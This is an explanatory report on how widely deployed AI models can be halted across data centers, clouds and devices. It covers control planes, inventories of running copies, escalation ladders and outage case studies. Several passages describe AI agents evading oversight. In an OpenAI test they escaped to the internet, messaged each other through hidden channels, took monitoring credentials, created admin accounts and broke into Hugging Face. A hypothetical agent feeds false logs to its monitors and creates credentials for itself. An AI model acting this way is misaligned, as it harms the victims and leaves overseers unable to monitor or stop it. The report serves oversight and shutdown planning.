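# Halting AI that runs across many data centers, devices and copies: what is physically possible

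## What has to be stopped, and where a stop can be applied

An AI model in use is software running on computers that somebody owns, and people can stop it as they stop other software, by ending the program, disconnecting the computer or cutting its power. A widely used model is harder to stop because it runs as many identical copies in far-apart data centers operated by different companies, and sometimes also on phones, in cars or on servers its developer doesn't know about. Halting a model means ending all of its operation on a stated set of machines.

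How hard it is to stop an AI depends heavily on what has to be stopped. In *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Hall quotes Michael Vermeer of the research organization RAND, who considers a cutoff at a single site "probably technically trivial" and a global one "almost impossible". Hall also describes a bill before the US Congress that would require developers of advanced AI to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut down their products. What such a requirement could achieve depends on how companies run these models.

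### How a large model runs

A trained model consists of its weights, a very large file of numbers. Anyone who has the weights and suitable hardware can run the model. Engineers call this step inference, as distinct from training, which produces the weights and takes far more computing power. Hyperstack, a cloud company, measured the weights of Kimi K3, a large model from 2026 that anyone may download, at 1,561 gigabytes. No single AI chip (a processor built for AI work, such as a data-center GPU or Google's TPU) has that much memory, so operators split the weights across a group of chips, which compute each answer together. The easiest arrangement for Kimi K3 is eight Nvidia B300 chips or eight AMD MI355X chips, according to *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a post by vLLM, the project behind a popular program for serving models. The group can also span several machines. In the setup given in vLLM's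 *Kimi K3* instructions, one machine takes the requests and the others only compute.

A group of chips loaded with a model's weights is one instance of the model. Each chip holds a part of the weights that the others lack, so losing one chip normally stops the whole instance.

A commercial service needs many instances, and operators have good reasons to spread them across regions. A region is a cloud company's group of data centers in one area, built to work independently of the company's other regions. Rye and Guedez (2026), in *Introducing multi-cluster GKE Inference Gateway*, cite regional outages, chip shortages in one place while chips sit idle elsewhere, and noticeable delays for distant users. In the Google product they describe, each region holds a pool of identical instances, and a gateway sends each request to the instance best placed to handle it. The operator sets the routing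 for all regions from one central cluster of machines, according to Google Cloud's documentation. If a region has trouble, the gateway automatically sends requests elsewhere, which engineers call failover. The weights can be stored separately from these machines. In Google's exercise for engineers, *Build multi-cluster GKE Inference Gateway*, clusters in two regions load the weights from a storage service, so the file would survive the loss of every chip in both regions.

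The control plane is the software that starts, stops and configures instances. In Kubernetes, the open-source system underneath Google's product, the operator states how many copies of a program should run, and the control plane maintains that number. It replaces copies that fail and moves work to another machine when one drops out. It responds the same way when someone switches a machine off on purpose, so a new instance soon appears elsewhere if spare chips are available. A lasting halt therefore requires setting the stated number to zero before, or at the same time as, any action against the machines.

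One model may also have several control planes. Anthropic runs its Claude models on three kinds of chips, from Amazon, Nvidia and Google, according to a company statement quoted by InfoQ (2025). Customers reach the models through Anthropic's own service and through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Amazon and Google operate some of these offerings themselves, according to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*. Anthropic therefore cannot remove its models from those machines through its own console.

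### What "stopped" can mean

People who want a model "shut off" may want any of four results: blocking its users, halting inference, deleting the weights, or ending effects the model has already set in motion. Strictly, a halt is the end of all inference by a given model on a stated set of machines, which is more than blocking users and less than deleting weights. Claude Opus 4.1, a model from August 2025, is an example of how each result can happen without the next.

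Anthropic retired Opus 4.1 on August 5, 2026, and since then requests for it through the company's own service have failed. The model stayed in use elsewhere because partners' clouds set their own retirement dates. AWS's *Anthropic — Claude Opus 4.1* gives January 8, 2027 as the end of its life on Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's model-rental service. After such a date, according to AWS, requests fail in all of its regions, except for customers who have a private arrangement with the provider. If those exceptions also lapsed and the last instance ended, inference would stop but the weights would survive. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists, so that it can bring old models back. Even deleting the weights would not undo what the model had already done, such as sending messages or installing programs. During a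 security test, another Claude model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 outside systems before the package registry removed it, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

Outsiders most easily confuse blocking access to a model with halting it, since a user may see the same error in both cases. On December 14, 2025, a routing fault kept requests from reaching the machines behind several Claude models for 78 minutes, according to Anthropic's *Elevated errors across many models* (2025). The models had not been shut down, and correcting the network setting restored the service. Similarly, a company's announcement that it has removed access for all users, such as Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), does not show whether instances may still be working on internal tasks.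 Even a model described as "retired" may still be available to users. Claude Opus 3 was retired on January 5, 2026, but remains open to paying subscribers, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

### Who holds the machines

A model is easiest to stop when all its instances run on machines that its operator owns or rents, because the operator has a control plane, accounts in known regions and staff authorized to act. It is harder to stop a model on edge devices, which are the phones, computers, cars, robots and other machines that run it locally. Each device has its own copy of the weights and may be offline for long periods, and the manufacturer can act only through a channel it built in beforehand.

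There are also copies that nobody controls centrally, mainly those of open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. Hyperstack ran Kimi K3 on 32 Nvidia H100 chips, an older type that the official instructions leave out, for $64 an hour. The model was answering requests eleven minutes after the software started. Anyone with that budget can do the same without telling the developer, and the developer can't switch that copy off remotely.

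A model with closed weights can run on machines controlled by someone other than its developer. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a white paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) imagine a mid-sized firm that licenses a developer's unpublished weights and adapts them for commercial cyber operations. The firm runs the resulting agent (a model set up to carry out tasks on its own) on leased capacity in a shared data center. The developer's license governs what the firm may build and sell, but gives the developer no means of stopping the agent.

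### Six rungs, from monitoring to the grid

Colgan and colleagues list the possible responses to an out-of-control system in order of escalation, with cutting electrical power last because it is the least precise and the most expensive.

| Rung | Action | Who acts | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detection and monitoring | Developer, or the firm deploying the model | The system hides what it is doing, or nobody is watching closely |
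| 2 | Voluntary network disconnection; canceling credentials | Developer, cloud provider | The agent has accounts or access keys that no human knows of |
| 3 | Shutdown of the model | Developer | Copies run on machines outside the developer's control |
| 4 | Shutdown of the facility | Data center operator | The operator refuses, is out of reach or is compromised; a court order takes time |
| 5 | Compelled network disconnection | Network carriers, internet exchanges, the data center's landlord | Many private parties must act, one missed path is enough to fail, and the legal powers are untested or a poor fit |
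| 6 | Disconnection from the electrical grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the agent uses machines abroad |

In the imagined case of the leased machines, the agent feeds the firm false logs, so monitoring shows nothing wrong. It has created so many credentials for itself that nobody has a complete list of them to cancel. The developer has no control over the hardware. These three options have failed before anyone outside the firm has heard of the problem. Only a landlord, some network companies and a utility can still act, and none of them knows much about AI.

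Colgan and colleagues give four ways everything before the grid can fail: the developer will not act, the developer cannot act, the system has turned the developer's own credentials and monitoring against it, or nobody agrees in time that the system is out of control. They argue that a capable adversarial system would try to cause all four at once by deceiving or pressuring the people in charge, so multiplying four small probabilities would understate the danger. The reasoning is sound as far as it goes, but the evidence is uneven. For the first two rungs, they cite signs from testing that agents may have been able to avoid monitoring and have obtained credentials unknown to their operators, but the failure of all the rungs together remains hypothetical.

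The ladder also covers only one facility and one country's law. A model served from six regions has up to six landlords, six sets of network carriers and six utilities, and the last three rungs have to work in every region. Colgan and colleagues also note that running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so the sites that could host one are smaller, more numerous and less visible than the sites that could have produced it.

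In *AI Kill Switches*, a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026) sort interventions by level of the technology, from hardware and buildings to networks and the software through which a model acts. They find narrow and broad actions at every level, whereas a ladder suggests that each step is blunter than the one before. A network intervention can block one address or many. An infrastructure intervention can disconnect one chip or an entire data center, so a well-aimed power cut may do less harm than a careless network cut. Each level has "intervention owners", the people with technical control of the switch, who may not be the developer. The Brown ladder is the better guide to who can still act when others have failed, while CSET's levels are more useful for choosing the least disruptive measure that will work. Feldgoise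 and colleagues want officials to ask, before issuing any order, where the incident originates, which measure or combination would stop it with the least disruption, who owns that measure and how to reach them, and how to verify the outcome.

### Four measures and a deadline

Methods of stopping a model, from a software command to a power cut, can be compared on coverage, speed, collateral damage and duration. Coverage is the share of the model's running instances that a method stops. Suppose an operator ends 190 of its 200 listed instances, but another 200 run on machines that are not on the list. The operator has covered 95 percent of the list but only 47.5 percent of all running instances. Speed is the time from the order to the end of the last instance the method reaches, so it depends on the slowest site. Collateral damage is whatever else stops, such as the services of other customers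 in a shared data center. Duration is how long the halt lasts before a person or an automatic process restarts the model, which can be only minutes if a control plane is still set to replace lost instances.

Speed matters most when the system itself can start again elsewhere. Colgan and colleagues put the point in a footnote: if an agent can re-establish itself on other machines faster than people can detect it and issue an order, pulling the plug is unlikely to work. Carrying out the order takes time too, so the full condition reads:

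detection + decision + execution < restart elsewhere

All times are measured from when the system slips out of control. Detection lasts until a responsible person knows this has happened, decision lasts until someone with authority orders the halt, and execution lasts until the last instance has stopped, including any search for the machines.

Suppose detection takes 6 hours, decision 5 and execution 3, for a total of 14. If the system takes 20 hours to start again elsewhere, the halt is complete with 6 hours to spare. If it takes only 10, the halt comes 4 hours late. Even instant execution would then be too late, because detection and decision alone take 11 hours, so only earlier detection or a faster decision would help.

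Figures exist for some of these times. At OpenAI, responders must pause an agent's suspicious activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. That limit covers one company's decisions about its own systems, and there is no such limit for a decision that needs a court or several companies. On the other side of the inequality, Hyperstack's eleven minutes are counted from the start of the software, on machines that were already available. If the weights are not yet in place, copying 1,561 gigabytes takes about three and a half hours at one gigabit per second, or 21 minutes at ten, and a system trying to move would first need access to a suitable group of chips.

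Colgan and colleagues warn, without giving figures, that some agents seem able to transfer rapidly to almost any device. A model the size of Kimi K3 can't do this, because most devices lack the hardware to run it. Such transfer is more plausible for small models, and for agent programs that send requests to a large model hosted elsewhere. These programs are light enough to move quickly, but stopping them on one device after another may achieve little while the model instances that answer their requests keep running.

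## Finding every running copy

People can stop only the copies of a model that they know about, so a halt starts with a list of running copies. For a commercial model, the production copies are easy to list because the operator sets how many run in each region. The other copies take longer to list because the information is spread across different teams and often different companies.

Researchers at the developer run the same model in tests and experiments, usually on separate clusters. Training also leaves behind checkpoints, copies of the weights that engineers save at intervals so they can resume a run after a fault or compare its stages. A checkpoint is only a file until someone loads it onto chips, when it becomes another running instance. Fine-tuning (training a finished model further on new data) produces derivatives with different weights, usually under new names that a search for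 the original's name will miss. These derivatives may still share the behavior that made people want to stop the original. Copies at partner clouds and private licensees also belong on the list.

The list also needs to include the passwords, access keys and accounts that each copy's agents hold. These credentials still work after the instance that obtained them stops, and agents running on another model can use them.

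Companies already keep records that reveal most of these things, though they keep them for other purposes.

| Record | What it shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Log of the scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to machines | Production instances, tests and research runs, with their owners, machines and running times | Programs that someone started outside the scheduler; the model in use, if the job's settings don't name it |
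| Storage log | Which account read or copied a file of weights, including checkpoints and derivatives | Copies made after the file left the storage system; instances that loaded their weights before the log's oldest entry |
| Billing records | Chips rented by each team or account, including forgotten projects | The model running on those chips; machines the company owns; the most recent hours or days |
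| Network traffic | Machines that are answering requests or contacting outside services | Idle copies; the content of encrypted traffic; work that stays inside one machine |
| Contracts and partners' reports | Partner clouds and licensed private deployments | The number and location of instances, unless the contract requires the partner to report them |
| Access-management log | Credentials issued by the company's own systems | Credentials for outside services, and any that an agent found |

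Each record has gaps, so engineers have to compare several. For example, they can compare the number of chips the scheduler lists as busy with the number that appear to be working from power readings. If a company has 10,000 AI chips, with 9,600 listed as busy but 9,760 drawing power for work, the 160 unexplained chips are enough to run 20 copies of a model that needs eight chips per copy. This check can reveal a copy running under any name, but only on machines the company knows it has. Proving that the remaining chips are idle is a separate problem.

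When investigators search for copies of a model, finding no trace of them in the logs is only weak evidence that none exist. Dubach makes a similar point about stolen data in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, which discusses a break-in from July 2026. Some data may have left even if reviewers see no bulk extraction in the logs they checked.

### How OpenAI shut down its research model

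That break-in led to the most detailed public account of a developer trying to stop one of its own models. OpenAI was running internal cybersecurity tests with ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can find and exploit security flaws, when the agents reached the internet and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the agents' activity came from an unreleased research model, and some came from GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model. OpenAI later published a technical report with a timeline of its response, in UTC.

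OpenAI had an early chance to stop the tests on June 27, when a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using an internal software service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. Heavy agent activity continued and made the service unavailable on July 4. OpenAI took it offline the next day, rebuilt it, and resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7, after which the agents broke into Hugging Face.

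Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* treats the June 27 decision as one of several missed warnings. Another came in late May, when an internal team saw an agent using the message board and some instances of forbidden internet access. The leaders of the July 5 response did not know how significant the agents' communication was, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Stopping the run on June 27 might not have prevented the break-in, since OpenAI interrupted its tests in early July and then restarted them. An earlier stop would probably have helped only if the tests had stayed off until someone understood what the agents were doing.

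The alert that led to the shutdown came at 12:03 on July 19, 22 days after the first alert. Agents had regained internet access at 00:06 on July 8, so detection took about eleven and a half days. Responders began stopping the active ExploitGym runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alert. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool itself. One agent created an administrator account at 16:48, which responders deleted about eight hours later, at 00:55 the next morning.

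In the first hours of July 20, responders terminated six pods (groups of programs that Kubernetes runs together) that the models had created. They also disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had set up. Later that day, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running and at first denied all outbound network access to workloads in the research environment.

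*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes were involved between July 7 and 13. A sandbox is an isolated virtual computer that carries out an agent's actions, while the model that chooses those actions runs on AI chips elsewhere. One instance of the model can serve many agents, so counting agents or sandboxes doesn't give the number of instances. Closing a sandbox ends one agent's work but leaves the instance running.

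OpenAI also had to stop the model outside this test. By July 23, it had received a report that all workloads using the research model's family were down, and it had locked those models' weights. On July 25, it stopped all training and inference related to the research model and its derivatives. On July 29, about ten days after the July 19 alert, it found and shut down one more checkpoint from the same family, which had been receiving little traffic.

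The day before that last discovery, OpenAI (2026) had announced that the research prototype was deactivated, encrypted and closed to researchers. This may have been true of the prototype, but a closely related model was still in service. The earlier dates are also hard to reconcile. If every workload in the family was down on July 23, little should have been left to stop on July 25, except perhaps derivatives not included in the first report.

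Responders spent the ten days deciding as well as searching. They began with one test and had no evidence until July 20 that it was connected to Hugging Face. The six days between the report that everything was down and the discovery of another checkpoint are the clearest evidence about the inventory, because the people in charge had reason to believe their coverage was complete when it was not.

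This inventory was also fairly easy by the standards of a large developer. Only a small number of OpenAI's staff used the research model, and the company had never released it, so there were no customers' copies to trace. The inventory probably covered close to 100 percent of the model's traffic on July 23. But a halt requires every instance to stop, and a search for busy machines will find quiet copies last. A commercial model with derivatives, partner clouds and licensees would take longer to trace, and much of the work would depend on other companies' records.

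Nearly all of this account comes from OpenAI. The security company CrowdStrike helped validate OpenAI's key findings, and the research groups METR and Redwood Research reviewed the agents' behavior. Their review covered July 7 to 13, before the shutdown began, so it can't confirm that the checkpoint from July 29 was the last.

OpenAI also took a measure that did not require a complete list of copies. Immediately after the incident, it paused inference by its most advanced models in research clusters for all runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. Staff then decided workload by workload what could resume, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). A copy that nobody has listed stays off until someone asks to restart it, but unrelated work stops too, and OpenAI reports great cost and delays to its research. The pause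 did not cover copies that only answered questions and had no such tools.

A company can keep a better list by monitoring every run from the start. Before the incident, OpenAI focused its monitoring on internal deployments and training runs of its most advanced models, and did not monitor every run that used tools. It now requires monitoring for all tool-using evaluations and reinforcement learning (training by reward) with models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the inference being monitored.

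Detecting a runaway model quickly does not ensure that it is stopped quickly. When a model escaped a restricted training environment in September 2026, OpenAI's monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026).

### What Hugging Face could stop

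Hugging Face ended the intrusion on its own systems without knowing whose model was behind it. The agents' attack lasted from July 9 to 13, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). The company fixed the flaws the agents had used to get in, removed their access and rebuilt the affected machines. It also replaced the exposed credentials and tightened its rules on what may run on its clusters. Hugging Face rebuilt roughly a third of its infrastructure, according to *SEC536*, a SANS security course description.

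Hugging Face wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (July 16, 2026) that it did not know which model had powered the agents. The model could have been a commercial one with its restrictions bypassed, or an open-weight one running anywhere. The company's log of more than 17,000 events recorded the agents' actions, but the model's inference ran on machines Hugging Face couldn't see.

A victim can end programs on its own machines, cancel credentials it has issued and block connections from particular addresses, but it can't end the AI instance that produces the commands. Agents were still active inside OpenAI on July 19, six days after the intrusion at Hugging Face had ended. Blocking addresses also has limited value because traffic may arrive through other companies' services. In this case, the agents had used an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal hosted there, so an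 address could lead investigators to an intermediary.

The victim's records can still help to find the model. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the break-in had affected its data. Three days later, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored and contacted the company again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response. Its investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server and an outside storage account that OpenAI had identified separately. By then a week had passed since the intrusion, and neither company could make sense of its evidence without the other's. A quick way for victims to send such traces to AI developers would have shortened the search.

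### Models on rented machines

Tracing becomes harder when neither the developer nor the victim controls the machines. A cloud provider knows which account pays for which machines, how many chips it uses and for how long. It can also measure the machines' power use and the volume and destinations of their network traffic. With a service such as Amazon Bedrock, the provider supplies the model and so knows which one is running. But customers who rent bare machines install their own software, and the provider normally can't see what runs on them. Contracts and privacy rules limit inspection, and customers can encrypt their files. Some machines also encrypt their memory in hardware, so even the provider's staff can't read it.

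The provider can sometimes tell training from inference by the pattern of use. Training keeps a large group of chips busy at a steady rate, with heavy traffic between them. Inference for the public uses smaller groups, and the load rises and falls with users' requests. These patterns reveal little about which model is running, because eight busy chips look much the same from outside whether they serve a licensed model or a stolen copy. Investigators therefore usually have to start from something the model has done, trace an address or credential to a provider, and ask the provider to identify the account. The provider can then stop the account's machines without learning which model they run.

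Customer identification, which means checking who a customer is before renting them machines, gives investigators a person or company to contact. It can also link a customer's accounts, perhaps across regions. It doesn't show what the customer is running. The identified customer also may not be the real user, who could be renting through a reseller or using a stolen account.

Even an honest customer may not know what its machines are doing. In the hypothetical case from Colgan and colleagues, a firm with a genuine, verified billing relationship runs a licensed model on leased machines. Over several weeks, the agent gains access to a few hundred organizations, including utilities and hospital systems. An identity check would lead investigators to the right firm, but its staff would have only the false logs to go by. The check would still be useful if the provider stopped every machine leased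 to the firm instead of asking which ones to stop.

Provider records matter more for inference than for training because inference sites are harder to spot. During training, thousands of chips work on one model and constantly exchange results, so companies put them together in large sites with fast internal networks. Outsiders can notice the large power connections and building permits these sites need. Separate instances of a finished model don't need to exchange results, so an operator could spread the 2,000 eight-chip instances that would fit in a 16,000-chip site across 2,000 different buildings. An eight-chip machine adds little to the power use of an ordinary data center. Location checks built into the chips might help authorities find it, but they would still have to learn which model it runs.

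Small rentals also make it hard to decide which customers a provider should identify. Hyperstack's 32-chip rental for Kimi K3 cost about $1,500 a day. A rule covering only customers who rent thousands of chips would apply to most large training runs but miss a rental this small. A rule that included it would also require providers to identify many customers with modest, ordinary workloads.

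## Taking a model out of service in every cloud region

Software commands are usually the quickest way to stop the copies an operator has managed to list. They are also the least damaging, because they end one model and leave everything else in the building running. For a model that serves the public from several regions, the operator has six things to do:

1. Refuse requests for the model at the gateway, in all regions at once, and freeze any queues of work the service has already accepted.
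2. Revoke the access keys of customers, internal users and agents.
3. Switch off every automatic system that adds, restarts or replaces instances.
4. End the instances.
5. Lock the weights, either by withdrawing permission to read the file or by encrypting it and withholding the key.
6. Get partner clouds and licensees to do the same on their machines.

Refusing requests comes first because it cuts off the public immediately and is easy to undo. But the instances stay loaded on their chips, and internal jobs may reach them without passing through the gateway. Work accepted earlier may also still be queued, and A-Team Insight's *Why an AI ‘Kill Switch’ Is Harder Than It Sounds*, an article for financial technology firms, warns that queued tasks may keep executing after a data center goes offline.

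The worst mistake is to end instances while automatic restart is still on. Suppose a team shuts down 20 regions one at a time, taking five minutes for each. If replacements start answering requests after eleven minutes, as Hyperstack's copy of Kimi K3 did, the first region will be back in service while the team is working on the fourth. No more than three regions will ever be down at once, so the team could continue all day without taking the model out of service everywhere.

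Refusing requests in only one region causes a similar problem. The gateway sends those users' requests to other regions, where automatic scaling starts more instances to meet the extra demand, so the total number of running instances may not fall.

Shutdown tools also need credentials, so responders who revoke every key at once can lock themselves out while the model keeps running. Facebook's engineers similarly lost the use of their own tools during the company's 2021 outage. It is safer to decide beforehand which few accounts will keep their access.

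The operator could reasonably lock the weights earlier than the list suggests. A lock keeps new instances from loading, unless their machines have saved a local copy, so it protects the operator if someone has overlooked an automatic restart. It doesn't affect instances that are already running, because they work from the copy in their chips' memory. OpenAI had locked the weights of its research model's family days before it found the last checkpoint in service. The operator should also send its request to partner clouds at the start, since their staff need time to act.

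### Why redundancy works against a stop

Cloud companies divide each region into zones, which are separate data centers or groups of data centers, so that a fault in one zone leaves the others working. In October 2026, an outside power fault took down a zone in Google's London region, and its work moved to machines elsewhere, according to Google Cloud (2026). Cutting the power to stop a model could also move its work to other machines.

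Requests can also cross regions without the user noticing. AWS's documentation page *Claude Fable 5.1* lists geographic and global addresses that customers can choose for requests to that Anthropic model. Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) found that the US address for the earlier Fable 5 covered three regions, in Virginia, Ohio and Oregon. Microsoft's customers can choose between a global and a US zone for Claude models, according to Virtualization Review (2026). If an operator removes a model from one of several regions behind such an address, users may see no change. A successful test request proves that a copy is running somewhere but doesn't identify the region.

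The arithmetic of redundancy is very favorable to a service and unfavorable to a halt. Suppose a model runs in 20 regions, and each has a 0.01 probability of failing in a given hour, independently of the others. Users lose the service only if all 20 fail together, which has a probability of 0.01^20, or 10^-40. Now suppose the operator orders a halt, and each region obeys within the hour with a probability of 0.99. The probability that all 20 obey is

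0.99^20 ≈ 0.82

There is an 18 percent chance that the model is still running somewhere after an hour, even though each region has a 99 percent chance of halting it. In most of these failures, only one region would still be running the model, an outcome with a probability of about 16.5 percent. On average, the halt would reach 99 percent of regions. For a 99 percent chance of a complete halt, each region would need about a 99.95 percent chance of halting the model.

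If failures are random and the odds stay the same, repeating the order in the regions where it failed raises the chance of a complete halt to 99.8 percent. Repeating it helps much less if the order failed because a region's machines were not on the list or because a partner's staff did not answer, since the second order will probably fail for the same reason.

Real regions are also not fully independent. Suppose one command reaches all 20 regions and works 99 percent of the time. The chance of a complete halt is then 99 percent, compared with 82 percent if the regions fail independently, but when the command fails, all 20 regions keep running. The average share of regions halted is the same either way. If any surviving copy could restart the system elsewhere, the shared command is the better choice, because leaving one region running is nearly as bad as leaving all 20. If the harm grows with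 the number of running instances, the choice is less clear.

An operator can use a shared command to halt the model everywhere and keep separate regional commands as a backup. If the shared command fails once in 100 times, and the regional commands then stop the model in every region 82 percent of the time, the chance of a complete halt is about 99.8 percent. The backup works only if the regional commands do not rely on the software that has just failed. Cloud companies have good reason to be wary of shared controls, however, because a mistake in one can take every region down.

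### Google's red button

On June 12, 2025, a mistake by Google caused many of its cloud services to reject outside requests around the world. The company's incident report, reproduced in Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), traces the failure to Service Control, a program that checks whether each request is authorized and within the customer's quota. Every region runs its own instance of the program with its own database, but Google's systems copy policy data to all the databases within seconds. At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time, a policy with blank fields entered the system. Service Control read it in region after region and crashed repeatedly.

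The fault had the same effect as an order to refuse requests at the gateway, and it spread worldwide almost at once. It also showed that such a refusal does little to the machines behind the gateway. Customers' existing rented machines and streaming services were unaffected, according to Google's first report, which appears in Pingoru's *Multiple GCP products are experiencing Service issues* (2025).

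Google's engineers repaired the fault by deliberately turning off the part of Service Control that contained it. They had included a switch for this, called a "red button", when they added the faulty code in May. Engineers were investigating within two minutes and knew the cause within ten. The button was ready to send out after about 25 minutes and had reached all regions within 40. Congdon (2025), in *When Red Buttons Aren't Enough*, thought this response quite fast, and it probably was. The switch already existed, one company controlled all the machines, and nobody had to debate whether to use it. Even so, preparing the button and sending it out took about 15 minutes each. The bad policy had spread within seconds through a channel built for near-instant copying, and the red button evidently used a slower one.

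The forty minutes also covered only delivering the command. In Google's large us-central1 region, full recovery took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes because the restarting programs overloaded a database they all needed. The outage had taken down Google's status page, so the company couldn't post its first public notice for about an hour. Some customers also lost the monitoring tools they ran on Google's cloud. People carrying out an emergency halt would need to track its progress with tools that don't depend on the systems they are shutting down.

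Google promised to spread global data changes gradually, with time to detect errors. This makes accidents less likely but could slow a deliberate stop, because a halt order sent through the same channel would also spread gradually unless Google kept a faster path for emergencies. Hochstein (2025), in *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up*, asks whether staged changes might cause new faults because regions would hold different data for a while. During a halt, this difference would mean that some regions had stopped serving the model while others still served it.

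Google also wants Service Control to "fail open", so that requests go through when a check breaks. That is sensible for quotas, but an operator who used such a check to block a dangerous model would lose the block whenever the checking software failed. Such a block should "fail closed", so that requests stay blocked if the check breaks.

### When the control plane fails

Four months later, AWS had the opposite problem when the software for managing its machines failed while the machines themselves kept working. On the night of October 19, 2025, a fault in the company's Northern Virginia region left DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services rely on, without a working network address. The disruption lasted more than 14 hours. For much of that time customers could not start new machines, but machines already running "remained healthy", according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB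 Service Disruption* (2025).

Stopping those machines on purpose could have been difficult. AWS's management software keeps a lease on each physical server, which it renews every few minutes. Without a current lease, it can't change the state of customers' machines on that server, which includes shutting them down. Leases began to lapse after 11:48 p.m., and AWS did not restore all of them until 5:28 a.m. Many customers also could not sign in to the management console until 1:25 a.m., including some who were trying to manage machines in other regions. AWS gives no count of failed shutdown commands, so the difficulty is inferred from its description of the design.

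An operator in that position could still end the model's program from inside each machine if its staff could access the machines without AWS's console. Slow management software causes a milder version of the same problem. In May 2025, Google Cloud customers may have faced delays in creating, changing, moving or deleting machines during an incident that lasted 8 hours and 42 minutes (Google Cloud, 2025).

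The AWS outage also showed why automatic replacement has to be turned off before the instances are shut down. On the morning of October 20, faulty health checks caused automatic systems to terminate machines used by Lambda, AWS's service for running small programs. AWS was still having trouble starting new machines, so parts of Lambda were short of capacity until late morning. During a halt, an operator wants this same result, where machines are terminated and not replaced.

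Automatic systems can be slow to switch off, too. AWS's monitoring detected the health check problem at 6:52 a.m., but engineers did not disable the related automatic failover until 9:36 a.m. The original address fault came from two programs, which AWS turned off in every region worldwide after the outage until it could repair them.

That original fault was in the program that updates DynamoDB's addresses. AWS runs three copies of this program, each in its own zone. One copy was unusually slow. After it checked that its list of addresses was the latest, but before it applied the list, another copy applied a newer one. The slow copy then overwrote the newer list with its old one, and a cleanup process deleted the old list as out of date, leaving no addresses.

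A halt could fail in much the same way. Suppose a slow program reads an instruction to run 50 instances just before the operator changes the number to zero, then carries it out a few minutes later. The model would start running again even though everyone had followed the procedure. The operator therefore has to find and stop every program that can change the number, then check again after the longest likely delay.

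### Knight Capital's missed server

In both cloud outages, engineers could look for the cause while customers waited, but Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, was losing money the whole time. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reconstructed the case in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). In July 2012, a Knight technician copied new software to seven of the eight servers that sent its orders to the stock market but missed the eighth, which still had an old trading function named Power Peg. When the market opened on August 1, orders meant for the new software set off Power Peg, which kept sending orders to the market. In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades and lost over $460 million, or roughly $10 million a minute.

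Power Peg once had a counter that stopped the buying or selling when a customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 and moved the counter to another part of the software in 2005, without testing whether Power Peg still worked. For seven years Power Peg had no working stop, and nobody noticed because nobody ran it. A model's shutdown command can fail in the same way after engineers change the software around it, which is a good reason to test the command regularly.

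Knight's staff made the emergency worse while trying to fix it. They removed the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly, and the old function then started on those servers too, so all eight were faulty. Although restoring an earlier version is often a sensible repair, restoring an earlier configuration during a model halt could bring back the old instance count and restart the model.

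The SEC found that Knight had no procedure for halting the order system when it misbehaved, and that its technicians needed clear guidance on when to disconnect it from the market. The technicians searched for the cause while the system was still running. Disconnecting it first would have cost Knight some ordinary business that morning, but much less than it lost. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error with Power Peg, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

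### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On the evening of June 12, 2026, Anthropic deliberately withdrew Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 from several companies' clouds, three days after releasing them. The two share the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was open only to a small group of partners working on cyber defense.

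The dispute began after Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon told US officials about it on the evening of June 11, and officials spent hours the next morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. The models were still in service when the deadline passed.

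According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a written export-control directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. and barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using the models. The company says it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

Anthropic announced the suspension on its status page at 8:50 p.m., according to IsDown (2026), a site that collects such notices. At least some users kept access after the announcement. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) still had access at 9:01 and ran a program that sent Fable 5 a short message about once a minute. The last reply came just before 9:58. At 9:59 he got an error message that Fable 5 was not available, with a recommendation to use another model, Opus 4.8. Axios also reports that access ended at about 10 p.m.

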